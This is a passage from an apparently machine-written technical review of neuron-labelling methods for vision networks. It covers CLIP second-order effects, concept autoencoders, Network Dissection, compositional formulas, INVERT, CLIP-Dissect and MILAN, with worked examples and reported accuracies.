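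To find out where second-order effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used ViT-B-32, a CLIP model with 12 layers, and replaced the effects of all neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet pictures. ImageNet accuracy dropped most for layers 8 to 10. For layer 9 it fell to 29.6%, compared with 52.3% when they set the neurons themselves to their averages. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the change. The 52.3% figure is the better guide to what the running network loses without these neurons, since the 29.6% figure comes from editing a single route, which later layers cannot compensate for.

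Gandelsman and colleagues report that each neuron's effect is significant on under 2% of pictures. Replacing a neuron's effect with its average barely changed accuracy when this was done on all pictures except those where the effect was largest, but lowered accuracy significantly when done on the 100 pictures where it was largest. A larger model, ViT-L-14, behaved the same way, though its neurons' effects were weaker and spread over more layers.

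### Writing a direction as a sum of texts

A neuron whose effect pointed somewhere else on every picture would need a new description each time. So the researchers collected the pictures with the largest effects for each neuron and computed the first principal component, the single direction along which those effects vary most. They then approximated every effect as

$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l$$

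where $r_n^l$ is that direction, $x_n^l(I)$ is a number for the picture and $b_n^l$ is the average effect. In layer 9, the direction captures 48.2% of the variance. For the total effects of the same neurons, the figure is only 11.0%.

Although the approximation leaves out more than half of the variance, replacing every neuron's effect with it barely reduced accuracy. The missing part may be irrelevant to ImageNet's categories, or the errors of thousands of neurons may cancel out. If the errors cancel out, the approximation could be good for the layer but poor for each neuron, and descriptions of individual neurons based on it could be unreliable.

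The last step writes the direction as a weighted sum of text vectors:

$$r_n^l\approx\sum_{j}\gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

$M_{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's text encoder, and all but $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j$ are zero. An algorithm called orthogonal matching pursuit chooses the texts. It first picks the text whose vector best matches the direction and fits a weight. It then repeatedly adds the text that best matches what is left over, refitting all the weights each time. The candidate texts were the 10,000 or 30,000 most common English words, or about 28,000 short image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's categories.

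The results are more like lists of associations than labels. For neuron 4 in layer 9, the top words are "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". For neuron 2914, they are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the top image descriptions include a stretch limousine and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. The pictures on which this neuron has its largest effects show both cars and boats, so the mixed description is at least partly accurate.

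Weights can also be negative, which makes some lists hard to use. Neuron 974 has positive weights for "runners" and "races" and a negative one for "dolphin". When the candidates are image descriptions, it has a negative weight for a photograph taken during a race and a positive one for a hammerhead shark. In both lists the neuron's direction separates races from sea animals, but the signs are reversed, possibly because a principal component has no natural sign.

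The four texts are also only the first terms of a longer sum. Accuracy approached its original level when the researchers used 128 texts per neuron. Full descriptions did better than single words in short sums, but not in long ones. This model's shared space has 512 dimensions, and 128 texts chosen from tens of thousands can closely approximate many directions in it. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that any particular text suits the neuron.

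Better evidence comes from using the directions to find objects. For each category name, Gandelsman and colleagues selected the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched the name, regardless of sign, and averaged their activation maps. The averaged map marked the object's pixels with 78.1% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the best earlier method they tested. So neurons whose directions match a word tend, as a group, to be active where the named object is, though the test doesn't show this for any single neuron.

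### Tracing a phrase back to pixels

Converting CLIP into a B-cos network makes it possible to go from words to pixels. If $v(x)=W(x)\,x$ is the vector for picture $x$, and $\hat t$ is a phrase's vector scaled to length 1, their similarity is

$$\cos(t,v(x))=\frac{\hat t^{\,T}W(x)}{\|v(x)\|}\;x$$

The fraction is a row with one weight for every input value, so the phrase can have a contribution map like any neuron's. Arya and colleagues did this with a CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet-50. They made the usual changes for a B-cos network, then trained the encoder on either ImageNet or CC3M, a collection of captioned web pictures, to reproduce the original's image vectors. Without further training, it could still classify pictures by comparing them with category names. It came closer to the original's accuracy than a single linear layer trained on top of a frozen B-cos ResNet-50, which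 takes less compute to train.

The map for "A photo of a cow" turned out to be diffuse. CLIP's last layer forms the image vector as a weighted sum of vectors for different positions, most of which may have little to do with the cow. Arya and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with one that favours positions similar to the phrase:

$$\sum_i \cos^p(t,v_i)\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector at position $i$, and a larger power $p$ gives more weight to the best matches. With a high $p$, the maps concentrated on the right object in PASCAL VOC, a dataset with boxes drawn around objects. But they no longer explained the similarity that CLIP itself computes. Some position always matches a phrase best, so a sharp map for "cow" doesn't establish that CLIP would classify the picture as a cow.

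This method starts from a phrase and does not describe individual neurons. A B-cos CLIP would also yield an exact column for each hidden neuron on a given picture. One could compare these columns with texts, as Gandelsman and colleagues do, but Arya and colleagues did not try this.

### Naming learned concepts instead of neurons

Because many neurons respond to several things, some researchers instead name directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. Each direction combines many of a layer's neurons, so its name does not describe any single neuron.

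FaCT, the B-cos network with an autoencoder inserted, computes its answer from the concepts that the autoencoder finds, so the score of a category is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. In one picture, a "yellow" concept from an early layer supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The activation of a later concept can be broken down in the same way. For example, an early "curve" concept supplies 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept. These sums are exact for the network with the autoencoder, which gives slightly different answers from the network without it.

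This arithmetic doesn't produce words, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues named the concepts with CLIP-Dissect, which picks the word whose CLIP similarity across many pictures best follows a concept's activations. They tried it on six concepts that led the network to classify a basketball picture as volleyball. Taking the best of the top three words for each, they got "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". They had themselves described the "rugby" concept as a person with a shirt and the "flexible" one as limbs. The names are guesses made with a different model, even though the contributions may be exact.

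Some concepts do not correspond to anything that can be named. In early layers, a few were active on every picture, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts hold the average activation, which is needed for every reconstruction. The set of concepts also depends on how the autoencoder was trained. When the researchers varied how many concepts could be active at once, the resulting sets had similarity scores of 0.76 and 0.70 in two layers, where 1 means identical.

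Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, take the name from the learned direction itself. CFM, the Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model, builds on an ordinary frozen CLIP transformer and not on a B-cos network. It takes CLIP's vector for each of 196 patches and smooths it by averaging over patches that look related to another vision model, DINO. An autoencoder then rewrites each vector as a sum of about 12 concepts out of 8,192. The patch vectors are already in CLIP's shared space, and so are the concept directions. The first attempt at a name is simply the nearest text, where $\pi_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $T$ is the text encoder:

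$$\text{name}_i=\arg\max_v\;\cos\big(\pi_i,\,T(v)\big)$$

This works for general concepts but fails for specific ones because of how the autoencoder learns. Training requires the first 65 or so concepts to rebuild each patch vector as well as they can on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on up to the full set. Later concepts need to hold only what earlier ones left out, so the direction for baked potatoes lacks most of the information that identifies a potato. Its nearest text was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

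Wittenmayer and colleagues restore the missing part by adding the directions of the concept's parents:

$$\text{name}_j=\arg\max_v\;\cos\Big(b+\pi_j+\sum_{i\in\text{parents}(j)}\pi_i,\;T(v)\Big)$$

The constant $b$ is the autoencoder's bias. A concept counts as a parent if it is active for at least 75% of the child's total activation. In the hierarchy, "alloy wheels" is below "motor car", and "rim" is below "alloy wheels". In practice, the researchers also weighted each direction by its average activation on the 30 patches where the child is strongest. With the parents included, the potato concept was named "Baked Potato".

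To check the names, the researchers asked a language model whether the ten strongest concepts in a picture were present. CFM's names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random from its own list, and two earlier systems beat their own random names by 26.2 and 20.4 points. The check covered only whether a thing was somewhere in the picture, so a concept that responds to grass could pass with the name "cow" if there was a cow nearby.

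Annotators found just over half of the concepts they saw mostly or completely consistent, although a press release about the model, idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026), calls the concepts "clearly defined". The parents, on which the names depend, are even less reliable. A language model that judged 1,000 parent-child pairs found a clear direction in 376 and agreed with CFM on 300 of those. Wittenmayer and colleagues report this agreement as 79.79% accuracy, but 700 of the 1,000 pairs remain unconfirmed. They also show a concept for a texture or shape with no common word, which got the name "pigs knuckles".

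Switching concepts off is a more practical test. For each kind of object, the researchers had a language model select concepts by name, then removed those concepts and captioned the picture again. Cats disappeared from 78.0% of the captions that had mentioned them, but forks from only 24%. Removing the direction of the word itself, without using any learned concepts, eliminated cats from 18.6% of the captions and forks from 61.9%. On average, removing the named concepts worked 5 percentage points better than removing the word's direction.

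### What comes from the weights and what still needs images

| Method | What it connects with text | Read from the weights | Needs images for | Suitable networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects | A neuron | One vector per later attention head | Finding the main direction | CLIP vision transformers |
| B-cosified CLIP | The pixels of one picture | The linear map for that picture | Retraining, and the picture to explain | CLIP, after conversion |
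| FaCT | A learned concept | Contributions to and from the concept on one picture | Training the autoencoder, and naming | B-cos networks |
| CFM | A learned concept | The direction to compare with words | Training the autoencoder, finding parents and weighting them | CLIP and similar models |

No method works without images. The second-order approach comes closest, since it needs no training and its fixed vectors are available before any image is run through the network. Finding out which mixtures of those vectors occur still took about 5,000 images.

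The maps also come with different guarantees. FaCT traces a concept to the pixels that produced it, while CFM shows only activation maps. These have the same weakness as in any transformer, and smoothing blurs them further.

An ordinary classifier has no space shared with text, so a direction inside it can't be described by finding the nearest word. Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, instead collect the 100 pictures that best match the direction and pass them to CLIP. For one direction in an early layer of a ResNet-50, whole pictures produced the description "underwater", while pictures cropped to the region the layer could see produced "blue". The second description is more believable, because an early layer can detect blue far more easily than an underwater scene. CLIP's own associations also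 affect the descriptions, and a direction built to represent frogs was described as "mating".

### When the same neuron acts differently

In the two-head example, the neuron had the same activation on two pictures but pushed the output toward "wheel" on one and toward "road" on the other, so no single direction fits both effects. A principal component keeps the most common variation among the strongest effects, so the description can omit a rare or weak use entirely. Given the 48.2% figure, such differences are too large to treat as a minor correction.

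Mixtures cause a related problem. If one direction stands for both "yacht" and "cabriolet", the approximation adds the same blend whether the picture shows a boat or a car. A reader can't tell from the list of words which of the two activated the neuron. The reader also can't tell whether the real effect changes with the picture, because the approximation rules out such changes.

The second-order effect also leaves out how a neuron changes where later heads attend, which may matter a great deal even if what the neuron itself adds doesn't resemble any word. It also omits how a neuron activates or suppresses other neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge both omissions and leave them for future work.

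Even a perfect text direction would describe only what a neuron contributes, which may differ from what activates it. For example, the imaginary tarmac neuron would have a direction near "car", so someone using that label to predict activations would wrongly expect it to fire on a car in a showroom.

Context also affects learned concepts. In CFM, a parent may be absent for up to a quarter of a child's activation, and the name then describes a sum that isn't there. In FaCT, the later layers apply different weights to each picture, so the same "wheel" concept can support "school bus" strongly in one photograph and hardly at all in another.

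## Matching activations to a list of concepts

When a network shares no vector space with text, researchers can list concepts, find out which pictures or pixels show each one, and give a neuron the concept that best matches its activations. These methods differ in how they locate the concepts and score a match. All of them pick a concept from their list, even when what activates the neuron isn't on it.

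### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats each neuron as if it outlined one concept in an image, and looks for the concept it outlines best. Its probing dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts and merges several collections in which people marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and software gives every pixel one of eleven colour names. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

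For each neuron $k$, the method first finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the picture and marks the pixels above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for every picture $x$. It then compares these masks with the hand-drawn masks $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

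The concept with the highest IoU becomes the label, provided that the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, 1,500 pixels show wheels, and 500 pixels are in both groups. The union is 1,000 + 1,500 − 500 = 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 500/2,000 = 0.25. Half of the active pixels show wheels (precision), and a third of the wheel pixels are active (recall). The IoU is low if either precision or recall is low.

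With the same two areas, 97 shared pixels would pass the 0.04 cut-off. Over 90% of the active pixels could then lie outside wheels, and over 93% of the wheel pixels could be inactive. To measure what chance alone produces, *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) paired output neurons whose true concept is known with randomly chosen wrong concepts. The average IoU was 0.0077 in one network and 0.0007 in another, compared with 0.84 and 0.86 for the right concepts. The cut-off is therefore above the chance averages but much closer to them than to the scores of true detectors. Network Dissection also keeps the best of 1,197 scores, and the best of many chance matches scores higher than the average one.

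Low scores are partly a result of the method, however. It counts a neuron as active at only 0.5% of positions, so if a concept covers 5% of all pixels, its IoU can't exceed about 0.1 even when every active pixel falls on it. A neuron with an IoU of 0.04 for something as large as the sky may still have high precision.

These scores are hard to interpret. In 2020, Bau and colleagues replaced the method's hand-drawn masks with the output of a segmentation model, a network that assigns a concept to each pixel. One neuron in VGG-16, a scene classifier, matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, yet a cut-off on its peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, although only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes. If the error rate were the same for both groups, about 99%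 of the pictures above the cut-off would show something else, as with the Monarch butterfly neuron.

The 2017 paper reports that changing the IoU cut-off changes how many neurons get a label but not how the networks rank. The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore easier to defend for comparing networks than for judging whether any one label is right. The activation threshold matters more. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, describes one neuron that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both was "brown".

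### Which layers and networks get labels

Zhou and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment using an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. People had already described its neurons by hand, and raters confirmed which of those descriptions were valid. For each neuron with a valid description, other raters looked at 15 top image patches and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. These raters did not know whether a person or the software had written the phrase.

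| Convolutional layer | Neurons with a valid human description | Approval of human labels | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

The software did worst in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures are often the wrong labels for simple patterns. Even in the fifth layer, approval was 75% for neurons that detect objects but 39% for those that detect textures. The raters saw only the patches that activated each neuron most, so their votes measure precision, not recall.

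In VGG-16, the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, Bau and colleagues found only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts. Zhou and colleagues found the most distinct concepts in the last convolutional layer of ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This count favours networks with many neurons, and VGG had the most concepts per neuron. Networks trained on scenes had more distinct concepts than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising several objects. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

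Retraining a network can show what a neuron's label leaves out. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on objects and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept their concept. Among the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47 neurons, in texture for 31 and in colour for 18. One neuron switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Whiteness was evidently part of what it detected, though "dog" had been a fair label.

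### Rotating the axes

Earlier research had found random mixtures of neurons to be as interpretable as individual neurons. This suggested that almost any measurement of a layer's activity would match some concept, in which case labels for individual neurons would mean little. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this by rotating the representation.

At each image position, the 256 neurons of AlexNet's last convolutional layer produce 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Rotating the axes replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them. For example, if $a$ is the activation of a "wheel" neuron and $b$ that of a "dog" neuron, a rotation by 45 degrees produces the mixtures $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$. The first is high for wheels and for dogs, so neither label fits it well. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo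 it.

After a random rotation, the number of distinct concepts that matched fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller drops. The rotated layer was still about as useful to the network. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of a scene classifier on top of a rotated layer, the classifier reached an accuracy of 51.7%, against 51.9% without the rotation.

This is the best defence of the permissive cut-off, because if most labels were accidents of a low threshold and a long list, they should have been as common among the mixtures. The remaining fifth shows that some concepts do match a random direction. Top pictures alone would have been a poor guide here. One mixture's top pictures looked like those of a consistent head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron.

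The method only measures how well a neuron matches the concepts in Broden. It cannot identify a neuron that detects the corner of a room, an example from Zhou and colleagues, because Broden has no such concept. A neuron that detects only the legs of wooden stools gets a low score for "chair". In other cases the method assigns a related concept. For example, it labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

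### Logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks and the IoU score but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. An OR can add active pixels that lie outside the first concept. In the earlier example, suppose that 300 of the active pixels outside wheels lie on clocks, which cover 400 pixels in total. The label "wheel OR clock" then covers 1,900 pixels, 800 of them active, and the IoU rises from 0.25 to 800/2,100 = 0.38. AND NOT can exclude pixels where the neuron is inactive. If, instead, 600 of the wheel pixels are red and the neuron is inactive on all of them, "wheel AND NOT red" scores 500/1,400 = 0.36.

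There are too many formulas to try all of them, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. It scores every single concept and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of these with every concept on the list, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length. For one neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the IoU was 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river", and 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

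Across the layer's 512 neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some rise was inevitable, because the search for longer formulas includes the shorter ones, and part of it may come from fitting chance patterns in the probing dataset. But some of the longer labels are clearly better. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields had an IoU of 0.17, and the neuron turned out to detect sports fields in general.

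Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged 69% of them to be meaningful combinations. In 50 of these 88 cases, the words had an obvious connection, such as "sink OR bathtub OR toilet". In 28, the connection was only visual. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no word. The other ten were narrower versions of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. The formula for rails is accurate, but a person still has to look at the images to work out what a cradle and a bus have in common. Longer formulas make this harder. They also show people how to make images that fool the network, since pasting in the right object should activate the neuron.

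Beam search can miss the best formula because it never returns to a combination it has dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) measures how often this happens, using an algorithm that calculates the highest IoU any extension of a partial formula could reach. The algorithm discards the partial formula only if this limit is below a score another formula is certain to achieve. With formulas of up to three concepts, beam search returned a formula other than the optimal one for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet.

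Among the neurons with differing formulas, the average IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. Many of the corrected labels thus belong to neurons near or below the usual cut-off of 0.04, which La Rosa and Gilpin treat as uninterpretable. With Broden's overlapping concepts, the exact search took about 1.6 hours per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search, while faster beam searches took about two minutes.

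A more serious problem is that a formula can include a claim that cannot be tested on the dataset. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room, so this formula has the same IoU as the optimal one, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The optimal formula applies the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

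### Masks from a segmentation model

Hand-drawn masks take a lot of work to make, and they fix the vocabulary in advance. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead uses a segmentation model that accepts any list of words and marks the pixels that fit each one. The user supplies the pictures and words, and a beam search uses the resulting masks to find the formula. The user can then add words and run it again. The method also divides each neuron's activations into five ranges and describes each range separately, so the highest activations may get a different formula from moderate ones.

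On a scene classifier and pictures that also had human masks, the average IoU for the highest range was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. This doesn't show that the model's masks are more accurate, because the two scores measure agreement with different masks, and a segmentation model may share some of the probed network's mistakes. The labels often changed too. The two versions shared only 56% of their labels in the highest range, compared with 91% in the second lowest. Some differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player", but others were errors, as when the model labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

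The method is more useful where no masks exist. For a network that classifies bird species, La Rosa and Gilpin used a list of species, colours and body parts. In a study with 100 volunteers, the resulting formulas scored 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the task. Formulas based on human masks, which had to come from a different set of pictures showing general scenes, scored 1.51. In those scenes, one neuron in the bird network matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, eight times the usual cut-off, although the network's training pictures contained no pool tables.

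Even an open vocabulary contains only the words that someone entered. One neuron in the scene classifier had a formula made up of trade names until the researchers noticed that the neuron seemed to respond to shop windows and added that term. The new term was included in the formula because it raised the IoU, so a bad suggestion would have done no harm, but a person had to make the suggestion. Visual patterns are hard to match even with the right word, because segmentation models are built to outline objects and often can't mark a pattern.

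### INVERT

If a method needs to know only which pictures contain a wheel, and not where the wheel is, it can do without masks. INVERT, the method that Bykov and colleagues introduced, reduces each activation map to its average, so a neuron has one number per picture. It then scores a concept by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random picture with the concept activates the neuron more than a random picture without it:

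$$\text{AUC}(f,c)=\frac{1}{|X_1|\,|X_0|}\sum_{y\in X_1}\sum_{x\in X_0}\mathbf 1[f(x)<f(y)]$$

$X_1$ is the set of pictures with concept $c$, $X_0$ is the set of all other pictures, and $f$ is the neuron's activation. Suppose that two wheel pictures have activations of 9 and 4, and three other pictures have activations of 6, 2 and 1. The 9 is higher than all three and the 4 is higher than two of them, so the wheel picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.83. A neuron unrelated to wheels would have an AUC of about 0.5.

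INVERT works for neurons without an activation map, including those in fully connected layers. It can also build formulas from concepts, with less computation than Mu and Andreas's method because it combines one label per picture instead of one per pixel.

Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output neurons, whose true label is the name of their category. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, INVERT named 73.2% of these neurons correctly, compared with 19.2% for Network Dissection. In a DenseNet, the figures were 86.9% and 19.1%. The test favours INVERT because output neurons give one number per picture, so Network Dissection has no activation map to compare with a mask. The masks were also only rectangles around the objects. On two networks that do locate objects, INVERT was 3.7 percentage points better than Network Dissection on one and tied with it on the other.

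In hidden layers, the two scores can lead to completely different labels for the same neuron. For one neuron in the third of four blocks of a ResNet-18, "car" had the best IoU and "ocean" had the best AUC. Ocean pictures were among those that activated the neuron most, yet the IoU of "ocean" was 0. Across that layer, the labels with the best IoU had an average AUC of 0.55, so knowing a neuron's label would barely help predict which pictures activate it more.

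AUC favours narrow labels. If a neuron detects dogs perfectly and 100 of 50,000 pictures contain dogs, a label that covers only 50 of those 100 still has an AUC close to 1, because the other 50 are a tiny share of the 49,950 pictures counted as lacking the concept. In simulations for *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues removed enough correct labels to halve a perfect IoU. This kind of AUC fell by 0.17 for the most common concept and by less than 0.001 for rare ones. INVERT therefore lets the user set a minimum share of pictures that a label must cover. In the experiments of Bykov and colleagues, a higher minimum led to broader labels with a lower AUC.

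Unlike Network Dissection, INVERT also tests whether an AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. But INVERT's ImageNet experiments used 1,473 concepts, and with that many, dozens would pass the usual 5% level for a neuron that responds to none of them. A significant result for the best concept is therefore weak support unless the test accounts for the number of concepts searched.

A label can have an excellent score even when the list lacks a concept that fits the neuron better. INVERT labelled one neuron "African chameleon", but Bykov and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to use Chinese watermarks, which are common in some ImageNet categories. The original list had no concept for Chinese text, so they added 50 labelled pictures with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text. The neuron's label then changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

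### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for labelled pictures by having CLIP judge how well each word fits each picture. The user supplies any set of pictures and any list of words. The products of CLIP's vector $I_i$ for each picture $i$ and its vector $T_m$ for each word $t_m$ fill a matrix with one row per picture and one column per word:

$$P_{i,m}=I_i\cdot T_m$$

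The method then runs the pictures through the network under study and records the neuron's average activation on each. The label is the word whose column best matches these activations.

The obvious way to match them is the cosine between the column and the list of activations, but this found the right name for only 15.9% of a ResNet-50's output neurons. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that it gives too much weight to pictures that don't activate the neuron strongly. They got the best results with soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI). It first turns each row of the matrix into probabilities $p(t_m\mid x_i)$ that sum to 1 over all words, as if CLIP had to choose one word for picture $x_i$. The score of a word for neuron $k$ is then

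$$\text{sim}(t_m,k)=\sum_i \log\big(1+s_{k,i}\,(p(t_m\mid x_i)-1)\big)-\lambda\log p(t_m)$$

The weight $s_{k,i}$ is the assumed probability that picture $i$ is an example of what the neuron detects. It falls from 0.998 for the picture with the highest activation to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. The term $p(t_m)$ measures how well the word fits the top pictures of the layer's neurons on average. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much this average fit counts against the word, and is 1 in the experiments.

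The last term keeps vague words from scoring highest for every neuron. If a neuron has two top pictures and both weights are 1, the sum is the logarithm of a product. For "wheel", with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the product is 0.06. For "vehicle", with 0.4 and 0.4, it is 0.16. But if the average over the layer is 0.01 for "wheel" and 0.08 for "vehicle", the scores are $\log 6\approx1.8$ and $\log 2\approx0.7$, so "wheel" scores higher.

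The soft weights reduce the effect of a picture that doesn't fit a word. If a word has a probability of 0 on the hundredth picture, the factor for that picture is 0.03 instead of 0, so the word can still get the highest score. The same mismatch on the first picture lowers the score more, because the factor is 0.002.

CLIP-Dissect named 95% of the ResNet-50's output neurons correctly when it used SoftWPMI, ImageNet pictures and the 1,000 category names as its word list. On a scene classifier, it was right for 58% of neurons, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Both methods used Broden's pictures and concepts, but only Network Dissection had access to the human labels. Labelling five layers of the ResNet-50 on one graphics processor took 3 minutes and 50 seconds with CLIP-Dissect, over four hours with Network Dissection and well over 14 hours with Compositional Explanations.

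Output neurons are the easiest to describe because each one is trained to respond to a single named category, and here the list of concepts included the right name. Oikarinen and Weng report that, for 500 randomly chosen neurons, the description was a good match in 65.5% of cases on average.

CLIP-Dissect can name a neuron's concept even when no picture in the probing dataset shows it. Using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures without dogs or birds, it correctly named 46 of 118 output neurons for dog breeds and 22 of 59 for birds. It identified a heron neuron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Apparently, CLIP and the network both detected a slight resemblance to herons in the same pictures. This is useful when the probing dataset is incomplete, but it also means users can't always check a label by looking for the concept in the top pictures.

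The score hardly tests recall because only the top 100 pictures count. When Oikarinen and colleagues simulated adding enough wrong pictures to a perfect concept to halve its IoU, the related WPMI score fell by only 0.03. A label that is too broad can therefore score almost as well as the right one, although the last term of the formula reduces this problem when the broad label also fits many other neurons.

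CLIP-Dissect also discards the position of the activation. If a neuron responds to the wheels in pictures of cars, "car" may fit those pictures better than "wheel", and the score would not correct this. In early layers, CLIP-Dissect sometimes assigns a high-level concept to a neuron that detects something simpler. Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on material that CLIP handles badly, such as astronomical images. Changing the vocabulary requires only a new word list, but the label must still come from that list. When they replaced the 1,000 category names with 20,000 common English words, the average similarity between the chosen labels and the true names fell from 0.97 to 0.53. No single word could fully describe a neuron that detects red bicycle wheels seen from the side.

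## Having language models write the description

A matching method can choose "red bicycle wheels seen from the side" only if that phrase is already on its list. A language model can write the phrase itself, but it can also write a plausible phrase for pictures that have nothing in common. Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways to make the descriptions reflect more accurately what the neuron responds to.

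### A captioner trained on human descriptions

MILAN, the system from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, works like an image captioner, but it describes a set of image regions instead of a whole image. Hernandez and colleagues trained it on descriptions they collected from people for neurons in image classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer. Each person saw a neuron's 15 exemplars with the active regions highlighted and summarized those regions in one sentence. People often described the same neuron differently. For one AlexNet neuron, the three descriptions were "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus".

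A ResNet-101 turns each of a new neuron's 15 exemplars into a vector that mostly reflects the highlighted region. A small language model then writes a phrase from these vectors. This model estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person who saw the exemplars $E$ would write the description $d$. A second language model, trained on the descriptions without the pictures, estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ about an arbitrary neuron.

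Choosing the text with the highest $p(d\mid E)$ favours vague phrases, because they are seldom wrong. MILAN instead looks for high pointwise mutual information, the idea behind CLIP-Dissect's score as well:

$$\text{pmi}(d;E)=\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)$$

Suppose the exemplars show wheels, and the captioner gives "round objects" a probability of 0.10 and "wheels" 0.06. People write "round objects" about many neurons, so its $p(d)$ is 0.05, while the $p(d)$ of "wheels" is only 0.002. The exemplars therefore make "round objects" twice as likely as usual and "wheels" thirty times as likely. The scores are $\log 2\approx0.7$ and $\log 30\approx3.4$, so the chosen description is "wheels", even though "round objects" is the more probable text.

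At full strength, this score favors improbable phrases too much. A clumsy phrase such as "wheel rim spoke wheel" might have a $p(d\mid E)$ of 0.0001 and a $p(d)$ of 0.000001, a ratio of 100, and would score higher than "wheels". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply $\log p(d)$ by 0.2 and consider only 50 phrases to which the captioner assigns high probability. The scores then become −1.57 for "wheels", −1.70 for "round objects" and −6.45 for the clumsy phrase.

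MILAN was tested by leaving out one network at a time, training on the rest, and comparing its descriptions of the left-out network's neurons with those people had written. The comparison used BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are. On four classifiers, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, the most probable caption between 0.27 and 0.34, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. Choosing captions by mutual information instead of probability raised the score by 0.08 on one network and 0.01 on another.

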